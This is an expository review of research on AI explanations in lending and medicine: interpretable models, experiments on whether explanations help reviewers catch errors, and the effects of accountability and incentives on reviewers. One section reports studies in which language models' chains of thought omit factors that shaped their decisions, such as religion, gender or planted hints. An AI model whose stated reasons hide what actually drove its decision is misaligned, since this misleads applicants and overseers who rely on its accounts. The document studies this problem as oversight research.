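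### Models that people can read directly

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for important decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes, which are models too complicated or too secret for people to follow. An attribution or a counterfactual gives only a partial view of a complex model, whereas people can read a scorecard directly, without an approximation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. The proposal is realistic for lending because, as Hinns and colleagues point out, retail banks have long used simple scorecards, though no law obliges them to.

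The usual objection to simpler models is that they are less accurate. Krishna and colleagues observe that complex models such as deep neural networks often do better. A lender can measure the difference by training both kinds of model on its own past loans and comparing their errors. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, most people never try this. If the simpler model is less accurate, it will tend to refuse more applicants who would have repaid. Krishna and colleagues also cite research in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing a model's mistakes.

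Even with an interpretable model, the lender still influences which reasons it gives. Suppose the lender replaces the model in the table with a scorecard that starts at 0.10 and adds 0.10 for an employment gap and 0.15 for high debt. An applicant with only a gap scores 0.20, one with only high debt scores 0.25, and one with both scores 0.35. The lender refuses exactly the same people as before. But debt is now the larger factor, whereas the gap was larger in the original model, so faithful explanations of the two models would rank the reasons differently.

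*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets, and found that the models ranked the factors very differently in 35.4% of comparisons. Models of the same type mostly agreed, and the disagreements arose mainly between types, such as decision trees and linear models. A faithful explanation therefore shows the applicant how this lender's model reached its result, but does not establish why people default. A lender choosing between equally accurate models could also pick the one whose reasons look best.

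A readable model doesn't protect against bad data either. If the bureau reports a settled debt as unpaid, the scorecard still adds its 0.15, but the applicant can see that it did.

### Language models that state their reasons

A lender might have a language model read the whole application and write a recommendation. Many such models first produce a chain of thought, a text that works through the problem. This text is also an output of the model, and it can leave out something that influenced the recommendation, even though it reads like the reasoning behind it.

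In one common test, researchers add a hint to a question and, when the hint influences the answer, check whether the model's chain of thought mentions it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, mention these hints significantly more often than other models do. They still leave many out: in *Lie to Me* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the answers it had influenced.

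Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that nobody had planted. They gave seven language models 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A separate model suggested facts that might sway the decisions, and software then produced two versions of each application, meant to differ only in one such fact. The researchers reported a hidden influence if the fact shifted approvals significantly in one direction and the stated reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

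Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. Five of the seven models favoured women, by between 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

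The reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many hidden influences on its loan decisions as a comparable standard model, so reasoning training did not help here. The results with planted hints were more encouraging, perhaps because an explicit hint is easier to mention than a slight preference. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) also warns against taking visible deliberation as a sign of fairness. In its tests, reasoning removed some biases but created others, and the new differences between matched cases could be five times as large as the reductions.

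The loan study has limits. Its models date from 2025, its applications were artificial, and the software may sometimes have changed more than the intended fact. Some factors the models didn't mention could also be legitimate. But the test was lenient about what counted as a mention. If a model wrote that an applicant's ethnicity was irrelevant, the researchers counted ethnicity as mentioned, even if it had changed the decision.

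There is also evidence in favour of language models' explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models to judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would leave, and to explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

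gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Their own explanations also helped more than those written by other, stronger models that had given the same answer, which suggests that the models' own explanations contain information an outside observer lacks.

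But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

The two studies are compatible because an explanation can help predict most of a model's decisions and still omit a preference that changes three or four in every hundred. The lender could reasonably use such explanations to help an officer understand a recommendation, but not as evidence that religion played no part in it.

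*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models' explanations of themselves, partly because the same input can produce different answers and explanations each time. Asking for an explanation may also affect the answer. If the lender asks for reasons only after the applicant complains, it may therefore receive a new justification that has little to do with the original decision.

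### Which questions an explanation can answer

Even a faithful explanation answers only some questions about a decision.

| Kind of explanation | Why this result? | What would change it? | Is the system biased overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Partly, relative to a stated baseline | Not reliably | No |
| Counterfactual | Partly, since other changes might also suffice | Yes, for the change it names | No |
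| Similar cases | Only a hint | No | No |
| Interpretable model | Yes | Yes | Only partly, since the rules do not show their effect on each group |
| Language model's stated reasons | Partly, with possible omissions | Often a useful guide, sometimes misleading | No |

A counterfactual is also reliable only while the system stays the same. The applicant who pays off the debt and returns next year may face a retrained model or a different cut-off.

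Detecting bias across the whole system requires tests on many cases. Slack and colleagues' credit model based its decisions on gender alone, yet its explanations looked harmless. A simple count of approvals among men and women would have exposed the bias. Bordt and colleagues likewise argue that examiners often do better to test decisions directly than to test explanations.

Counts can mislead in less extreme cases, because groups may differ in income or debt. Paired tests like those of Arcuschin and colleagues deal with this by changing one fact in a file and keeping the rest the same. They need many pairs, because with an effect of 3.7 points, most applicants would receive the same decision in both versions. Even a careful reading of one refusal would therefore probably not reveal the effect.

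But testing thousands of files would not help the applicant with the settled debt. Even if the model treated every group equally and made few errors overall, as it might, this refusal would still be wrong. To find the error, someone has to tell the applicant that the debt counted, check the receipt and rerun the score without the debt.

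## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation protects the applicant only if the officer notices that the debt behind the high score is settled and then overrides the recommendation. Many experiments have tested whether explanations lead people to do this. Their results are easier to judge once we know how good a reviewer has to be for overriding to help at all.

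### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose an AI system makes yes-or-no recommendations on 1,000 loan files and gets 100 of them wrong. A recommendation is wrong here if the lender would reverse it on learning the correct facts, as with the settled debt. An officer reviews every file, corrects a share *c* of the 100 wrong recommendations, and mistakenly overrides a share *o* of the 900 right ones. The review changes the number of correct decisions by

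100*c* − 900*o*

so it helps only if *c* is more than nine times *o*. An officer who corrects 40% of the errors and overrides just 5% of the right answers fixes 40 files and spoils 45. The lender would have done slightly better without the review.

This becomes harder as the AI's error rate, *e*, falls, because *c* must be more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times *o*.

| AI errors in 1,000 files | Review helps only if | If *o* is 5%, the officer must correct more than |
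|---|---|---|
| 250 | *c* > 3*o* | 15% of the errors |
| 100 | *c* > 9*o* | 45% of the errors |
| 20 | *c* > 49*o* | 245% of the errors, which is impossible |

This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. A hospital that considers a missed tumour far worse than an unnecessary biopsy may sensibly accept more mistaken overrides that lead to biopsies. But the calculation shows why a high override rate is poor evidence of good oversight. After the SCHUFA ruling, a lender has a reason to encourage overrides, because they suggest that its officers make the decisions themselves instead of following the score. Unless the officers can tell which recommendations are wrong, the extra overrides will mostly replace correct recommendations with wrong decisions.

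An explanation can raise accuracy by helping people correct more errors or by stopping them from overriding good advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

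At those rates, reviewers of the 1,000 loan files would correct 40 of the AI's errors and overturn 271 of its right answers without explanations. With explanations, they would correct 38 and overturn 229. Explanations would therefore lead to about 40 more correct decisions, although reviewers would catch no more of the AI's errors. The lender would still do much better by following the AI every time. These totals are not a forecast, because real officers would probably override the system less often if they knew it was right nine times in ten. But an experiment that reports only average accuracy cannot establish that explanations help people catch errors, because accuracy can also rise, as it does here, when reviewers overturn fewer right answers.

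### What the averages show

Much of this debate starts from a 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier results, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It covered 370 effect sizes from 74 studies, on tasks that ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices. On average, a person working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The pair tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Explanations made no clear difference to how well the pair performed.

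AI advice can be useful even without synergy. An officer who would get 70% of files right alone might get 80% right with advice from a system that is right 90% of the time. The advice has helped the officer, although the system would have been more accurate alone.

Haag used 27 articles on tasks with right and wrong answers to measure how much people benefit. Haag compared people who saw AI predictions with explanations to people who had no support, and separately to people who saw only the predictions. Each effect size is the difference between group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The last column converts the effect sizes into percentage points of accuracy, assuming that this spread is 10 points.

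| Predictions with explanations, compared with | Participants | Effect size (95% interval) | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 5.2 points |
| Predictions alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.9 points |

The two comparisons draw on partly different experiments, so the difference between their results is only approximate. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction.

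Even the overall average of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias on criteria such as whether the researchers described how they assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. The effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias. In those with a low risk it was only 0.05, which is not distinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero.

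No kind of explanation was clearly more effective than the others. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and the differences could be due to chance. Counterfactuals may still suit refused applicants best, but the officer has a different task, deciding whether the recommendation is right.

These averages cover very different tasks, and an average can be near zero even when explanations help in one setting and mislead in another. Haag also excluded experiments in which people saw the explanation only after finishing a task, as a lesson for the next one, so the results provide little evidence about whether people can learn from explanations over time.

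### Finding out who was right

An explanation might be more useful to someone who has learned when to believe it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro's meta-analysis and found that participants usually had very little opportunity to learn. A typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any conditions with feedback.

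The researchers then compared results with and without feedback. Zero here means that the person and the AI together did exactly as well as the better of the two alone.

| Condition | Effect sizes | Estimated synergy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback made no clear difference when people had no explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations increase synergy mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. For example, an officer might discover that the score tends to be wrong when the explanation mentions a short credit history. Without feedback, the explanation would only make the score seem better justified.

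The evidence for this is thin. The positive estimate comes from 24 effect sizes in at most ten studies, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The researchers repeated the analysis with each of the other study characteristics that Vaccaro's team considered, and the result kept the same direction. Those characteristics are therefore less likely to explain it, but other differences still could. In separate experiments published in 2024, Daehwan Ahn and colleagues did vary feedback. They found that it affected people's trust in an AI more reliably than explanations did, but neither changed performance much.

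A more recent experiment is also discouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% to 75% of cases. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of 20 decisions, everyone learned whether they had been right.

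None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its predictions, and much of the increase came in cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive texts, some of them exaggerated or manipulative, did not increase reliance further, possibly because readers found them unconvincing. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI, both with predictions alone and with neutral explanations, compared with 23–24% in the two persuasive conditions, though this difference could be due to chance.

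Feedback and explanations together do not guarantee better decisions, at least within 20 cases. The experiment does not refute Berger and colleagues, because it had no comparison group without feedback. Twenty cases may also be too few for people to learn when a system fails.

Loan officers have far worse opportunities to learn than these participants because they see outcomes late and only for the loans they approve. An officer who reads explanations but sees no outcomes is working under the conditions for which the table shows a negative estimate.

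Even when outcomes arrive, each one provides little information. Suppose the system gives a group of applicants a 12% risk of default when their true risk is 6%. About 6 in 100 of their loans will default instead of 12. A single repayment is almost as likely under either figure, so an officer who remembers a handful of borrowers has learned very little about the score's accuracy. Berger and colleagues warn that such noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning.

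The lender could give officers better feedback by preparing practice files, some with deliberate mistakes, such as a settled debt recorded as unpaid. It could then tell officers at once which mistakes they had missed. This would train them to find false facts, where the answer is clear, but not to predict defaults. A single-session experiment cannot show whether the skill would last.

### Reasons to reject a proposal

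Most of these experiments used cases invented or borrowed for the purpose. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ventures with a social purpose. The experiment used real entries and the people who screen them. The 228 evaluators, including 72 experts with ties to MIT Solve, made 3,002 decisions on whether 48 proposals for improving access to health care should go through to the next round.

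Each evaluator worked in two of three conditions, chosen at random. In one, evaluators read the proposals without AI. In another, they also saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal. In the third, they saw the recommendation with written reasons for it.

Reading the AI's reasons made evaluators more likely to follow its recommendation, especially when it recommended rejection, but did not improve their decisions beyond what the recommendation alone achieved. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the technology company Okoone about the latest version of the research, evaluators who read the reasons passed fewer weak proposals but rejected considerably more that a panel of four experts would have passed. Nobody yet knows which ventures would have succeeded, and the panel may itself be prejudiced against unusual ideas.

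The researchers' reading of the experiment has changed considerably. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an early draft by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues from 2024, had a more hopeful title and emphasis. It reported that reasons raised compliance with the AI's advice by 12 percentage points on subjective criteria, where evaluators had to rely on their own opinion, but made no significant difference on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against the facts. Records of mouse clicks also showed that when the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on its advice overrode it more often, especially if it came with reasons. The researchers took this as a sign of greater scrutiny, though people who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more. A summary by the D^3 Institute at Harvard recommended treating AI as a "sounding board" on subjective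 questions, even though evaluators had deferred to its reasons most on those questions.

By 2025 the paper described a paradox in which explanations meant to strengthen human oversight made people more compliant. That version still found that evaluators did better with AI recommendations, explained or not, than without AI. The 2026 version, which Wright (2026) quotes at length in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that only recommendations without explanations improved decisions. It argues that written reasons suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice, because people read the persuasive text and skip their own checks.

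The change is partly due to a difference in what was measured. The main results in the 2024 draft concern whether people followed the AI, while the later versions also compare their decisions with the expert panel's. Higher compliance is an advantage only when the advice is right. The two later versions differ on whether recommendations with reasons are better than no AI, so that result is less secure. Both report that adding reasons increased compliance without improving the quality of decisions.

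A lender that refuses a creditworthy applicant makes the same kind of mistake as someone who rejects a good proposal. If written reasons make loan officers more willing to accept recommended refusals in particular, the reasons will increase the mistakes the lender is least able to learn from.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* groups the remedies for overreliance into two main types. One encourages people to consider the evidence for themselves, for instance by making them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The other tries to improve their understanding of the system, usually with explanations. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of catching a mistake. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance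 when it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch.

"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI. Solving a large maze is hard, but following a highlighted path to see whether it runs into a wall is easy. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. When the explanation took effort to follow, much of this advantage disappeared. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for a correct one.

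The same trade-off applies to the loan officer. Suppose catching a wrong recommendation is worth 30 minutes of the officer's time, and one recommendation in ten is wrong. A check that would reveal any error is then worth at most 3 minutes per file. Reading all the receipts and pay slips takes 10 minutes, so the officer reasonably signs without reading them. But if the explanation names the debt, the officer can look for that one receipt, which might take a minute. That check is worthwhile if at least one in thirty such recommendations depends on a false record of a debt.

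An explanation such as "irregular income and a short credit history suggest difficulty in repaying" gives the officer no quick way to check the prediction. The officer can confirm that the income is irregular, but nothing in the file shows whether this applicant will repay, so the officer can only judge whether the argument is convincing. Explanations should therefore help people catch factual errors more often than wrong predictions.

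This would explain much of the evidence. At MIT Solve, giving reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI on the subjective criteria, which they could not verify. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, no fact in the table could settle whether a student had passed, so a fluent explanation gave people a reason to agree with the AI but no way to check whether it was right.

The idea also suggests that experts will find the same explanation easier to check. In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), wrong AI advice reduced lay people's accuracy by 14.6% when it came alone and by 21.1% when a language model explained it. Correct advice helped them more with an explanation than without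 one. Lay people thus relied more on the AI when its advice was explained, whether that advice was right or wrong, presumably because they could not tell whether a described feature was visible in the photograph.

Physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Adding explanations to predictions also did not make physicians more accurate. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explained advice and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clearer benefit of explanations was that physicians' confidence better indicated whether they were right. This could matter in hospitals where doctors ask a colleague when they feel unsure.

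The effort needed to check an answer plausibly explains these results, but this is a post hoc interpretation, because the proposal, student and skin experiments were not designed to vary that effort. A maze is also an unusually favourable case, because following the path shows whether the whole answer is right, whereas a receipt confirms only one fact about an applicant. Even easy checks depend on faithful explanations, because an officer directed to the wrong document will find nothing wrong and feel reassured. Some people also prefer not to see an explanation when it might reveal something uncomfortable.

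### Reviewing a system that outperforms its reviewers

On some tasks, AI now outperforms the people who might review it by so much that overriding it is hard to justify. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which works through a case step by step by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

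Diagnosis differs from a yes-or-no decision because rejecting a wrong answer does not supply the right one. In 100 difficult cases, the system gets 17 wrong. If physicians were as likely to solve those 17 as any others, they would get about 6 of them right. A physician who spotted every one of the system's errors and changed nothing else would raise the number of correct diagnoses from 83 to 89. One who always preferred their own diagnosis would lower it to 36. One who replaced the system's diagnosis with a different one in ten randomly chosen cases would, on average, discard about eight correct diagnoses and correct less than one wrong one.

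The comparison probably makes the system look somewhat better than it is. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네* (박, 2026), cites the objection that hospitals would give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, not to generalists like those in the study. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. The physicians also worked without the AI, so the study did not measure how well they would review its diagnoses. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes another study with a similar result, published in *Science* in April by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center.

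Where the AI outperforms people by this much, a person asked to approve every answer is likely either to sign off routinely or to make harmful overrides. Explanations do not easily solve this. As errors become rarer, each check is less likely to find one, so even a quick check may stop seeming worth the effort. Using the earlier figures, if only 2% of recommendations were wrong, a check would be worth at most 36 seconds of the officer's time.

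Review can still help if it focuses on the cases where the system is weakest. Suppose the lender's system marks 100 of its 1,000 recommendations as uncertain, and these include 40 of its 100 errors. Suppose also that an officer corrects half of the errors in the files they review and wrongly overrides 10% of the correct recommendations.

| Files reviewed | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
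|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 90 | −40 |
| The 100 uncertain ones | 20 | 6 | +14 |

In the second row, the review helps because errors are much more common in the files the officer opens, not because the officer is more skilled. The officer can also spend longer on each file. Two minutes on each of 1,000 files takes 2,000 minutes, the same as 20 minutes on each of 100 files, which is enough to read every receipt and pay slip. The officer might then do better than these rates suggest.

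The other 60 errors would go through without review, and the settled debt would probably be among them. A clearly recorded debt gives the system no grounds to mark a file as uncertain, even if the record is false. A wrong entry in a patient's history could cause the same problem in a hospital, however good the diagnostic system is. The applicant or patient is often best placed to notice the error, so a complaint is a good reason to review a file that the system did not mark as uncertain.

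## Experiments on answerability, blame and incentives

An explanation that names the settled debt may let the officer check it in a minute, but the officer may have little reason to do so, because checking takes time and a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant. The usual remedy is to make the officer answerable for the decision, in the hope that people check a score more carefully if they may have to defend a refusal based on it. Psychologists have tested this idea for decades and found that it works only under certain conditions.

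### Judging the process or the outcome

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically if they know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement. People should also not know the audience's view, because otherwise they tend to drift towards it. If people commit to a decision before learning that they must justify it, they tend to defend it.

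A lender can easily fail to meet these conditions. If the manager often says that the system is better than people, officers know which answer will please the manager. If an applicant complains three months after being refused, the officer already has a decision to defend.

Lerner and Tetlock also distinguished accountability for the process from accountability for the outcome. An officer accountable for the process must explain how they decided, for example whether they compared the recorded debt with the receipts, while one accountable for the outcome is judged by what happened to the loan.

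Outcome accountability in lending depends heavily on luck and mostly punishes one kind of mistake, which is lending to someone who defaults. Suppose an officer overrides ten recommended refusals, and each applicant's true risk of default is 6%, well below the cut-off of 10%. All ten overrides are good decisions, but the chance that at least one of the borrowers defaults is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. If the officer had refused all ten, there would have been no defaults. An officer judged only on defaults is therefore safer accepting every recommended refusal.

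Process accountability avoids this problem, but it depends on the manager asking good questions. If the manager asks only whether the officer "considered all the documents", the officer will just say yes. Researchers still disagree about which kind of accountability produces better judgement. Sluga also discusses this question in *Hour of Judgment*.

### Answerability with automated advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) ran the classic experiment on automation. Students carried out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who were answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than the others. They missed fewer events that the aid had failed to flag and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. It therefore matters what people are answerable for. For example, a lender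 that checks only whether its officers finish 210 files a day makes them answerable for speed rather than accuracy.

The result was weaker with professionals. In a 1998 simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

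More recent experiments have used financial incentives. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films. The researchers chose details that the AI would almost always get wrong, and participants could decline to answer any question. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. They saw a reminder of these stakes before every question.

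| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

Putting money at stake led people to consult the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and those with access to it gave more correct answers. But on these figures they still lost about 6 cents per question, and they could have avoided any loss by declining every question. In another of the experiments, access to the AI more than doubled people's confidence when no money was at stake.

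For a loan officer, the equivalent of declining to answer is asking for more documents or passing the file to a colleague. The results suggest that officers are less likely to do either when they see an AI recommendation, and that a financial penalty for mistakes only partly corrects this. The results do not measure how often AI advice is wrong, because the researchers deliberately used a model that failed on these questions. More capable models answered many of them correctly.

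Pressure can also make people use advice less well. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that personal stakes led people to rely on AI advice more appropriately in some conditions and less appropriately in others, and that explanations sometimes offset the harm. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, suggest that accountability could backfire because people who must defend a decision examine their sources more critically, and so may hold an algorithm's known error rate against it even when that rate is low. If the system is usually right, most of the resulting overrides would be mistakes.

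Researchers at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore are running a more direct test of how accountability for an AI's errors affects people's reliance on its forecasts (*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, AEA RCT Registry, 2026). The trial is due to end in December 2027.

### Wanting the score but not the reasons

Loan officers who are rewarded when borrowers repay have a reason to want accurate predictions, but they may also have a reason not to find out how the system makes those predictions. Chan (2026) tested this in *Preference for Explainable AI*, using real loans of 10,000 dollars from a private American lender.

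Online participants acted as loan officers for two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), let them follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both. Participants knew that if the researchers selected their response at random, it alone would determine whether the lender approved the loans. Some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*.

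*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one. People paid for repayment were more likely to look at the score but also more likely to skip the explanation, especially if they had learned it might involve race and gender. In a condition that drew attention to checking for fairness, the gap was about 10 percentage points, or 8.8 according to Altiorem.

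One possible reason is that people with money at stake wanted to concentrate on the score and not read further. Chan tested this by replacing the borrowers' race and gender with an irrelevant detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. The gap almost disappeared. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. The repayment bonus therefore seems to have made people avoid discovering specifically that the AI was marking borrowers down for their race or gender.

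This kind of wilful ignorance explains some of the avoidance but not most of it, because more than half of the participants skipped the explanation and the gap between the two pay schemes was only about 10 points. Many people probably did not think the explanation was worth reading.

When the explanations revealed that race and gender had raised the high-risk borrower's score, participants were 7.4 percentage points (40.6%) more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, according to Altiorem. Those figures imply an increase from about 18% to 26%, so most participants who learned of the bias still did not override the AI.

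If a lender pays loan officers based on repayment and makes explanations optional, the officers may therefore not open them in the cases where discrimination is most likely. The lender could show the explanation every time, but written reasons made evaluators at MIT Solve more likely to follow the AI's recommendations.

### Undervaluing an explanation when it becomes useful

Chan's second experiment removed the question of fairness. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation revealing whether the gap was the reason, under a pricing procedure that rewards honest answers. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate and had not been dismissed.

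That information should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose the label is equally likely to come from the gap or from something else, such as debts. Before participants know about the certificate, the two reasons look equally bad, and borrowers like this repay only 40% of the time. Participants should therefore predict a default whichever reason the explanation gives. They will be right 60% of the time with or without the explanation, so it has no value to them.

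Now suppose they learn that the gap was harmless. If the gap led to the label, the borrower's real chance of repaying is 90%, but if debts led to it, the chance is still 40%.

| What participants know | Best prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate only | Repayment | 65% |
| The certificate, and the gap caused the label | Repayment | 90% |
| The certificate, and something else caused the label | Default | 60% |

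With the explanation, they would be right 75% of the time on average, compared with 65% without it. In these invented figures, the explanation now adds 10 percentage points of accuracy, whereas before it added nothing.

Participants instead valued the explanation 25.6% less after learning about the certificate. Their valuations rose only when Chan guided them through the logic, and then by 23.7%. Chan describes the drop as a failure of contingent reasoning, meaning that people did not think through what they would do after each possible answer. They may have felt that they now understood the gap and had nothing more to learn.

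The officer who has seen the receipt for the settled debt is in the same position. The receipt matters only if the score counted the debt, in which case the score is wrong. The officer needs an explanation of the score to find out whether it did, but may feel that the receipt has already answered the question. Training on this point might help, since a short tutorial reversed the error in the experiment.

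### Shifting responsibility to the AI

Explanations might also affect how responsible people feel. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, gives diffusion of responsibility as a possible cause of automation bias. People tend to feel less responsible for a task they share with others, and the same can happen when they share it with a machine.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (*Decision Support Systems*, 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for this effect among 200 people who judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. Participants made their own judgement, then saw the AI's and could change their answer. For 102 of them, the AI's answer came with a SHAP explanation of which facts about the car had influenced it. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and participants got no feedback on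 their performance.

Afterwards, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it seemed and how responsible it was for the result. The researchers then estimated how these ratings related to how many times a person gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI. Each path in their model links two measures, and its coefficient shows how strongly they are related after accounting for the others. Multiplying the coefficients along an indirect route gives the strength of the relationship through that route.

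| Route from perceived transparency to adopting wrong advice | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through responsibility attributed to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Total | | +0.173 |

On this reading, a transparent AI helps people notice bad advice, but it also seems more competent and more responsible for the answer, and these two effects outweigh the benefit. Matschak and colleagues found no matching pattern for good advice, where neither trust nor responsibility significantly predicted how often people corrected their own mistakes by following the AI.

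The evidence for this account is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, so the causes could run the other way. One of the statements about responsibility was "the task outcome is the responsibility (contribution) of the AI". Someone who had just adopted several of the AI's answers could agree with that simply because it was true.

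The three ratings were also closely related, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. People who found the AI more transparent adopted slightly more wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.139. The protective direct effect of transparency appears only after the model adjusts for trust and responsibility. Random assignment allows a fair comparison between people who saw explanations and those who did not. The correlation between seeing explanations and adopting wrong advice was 0.105, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200.

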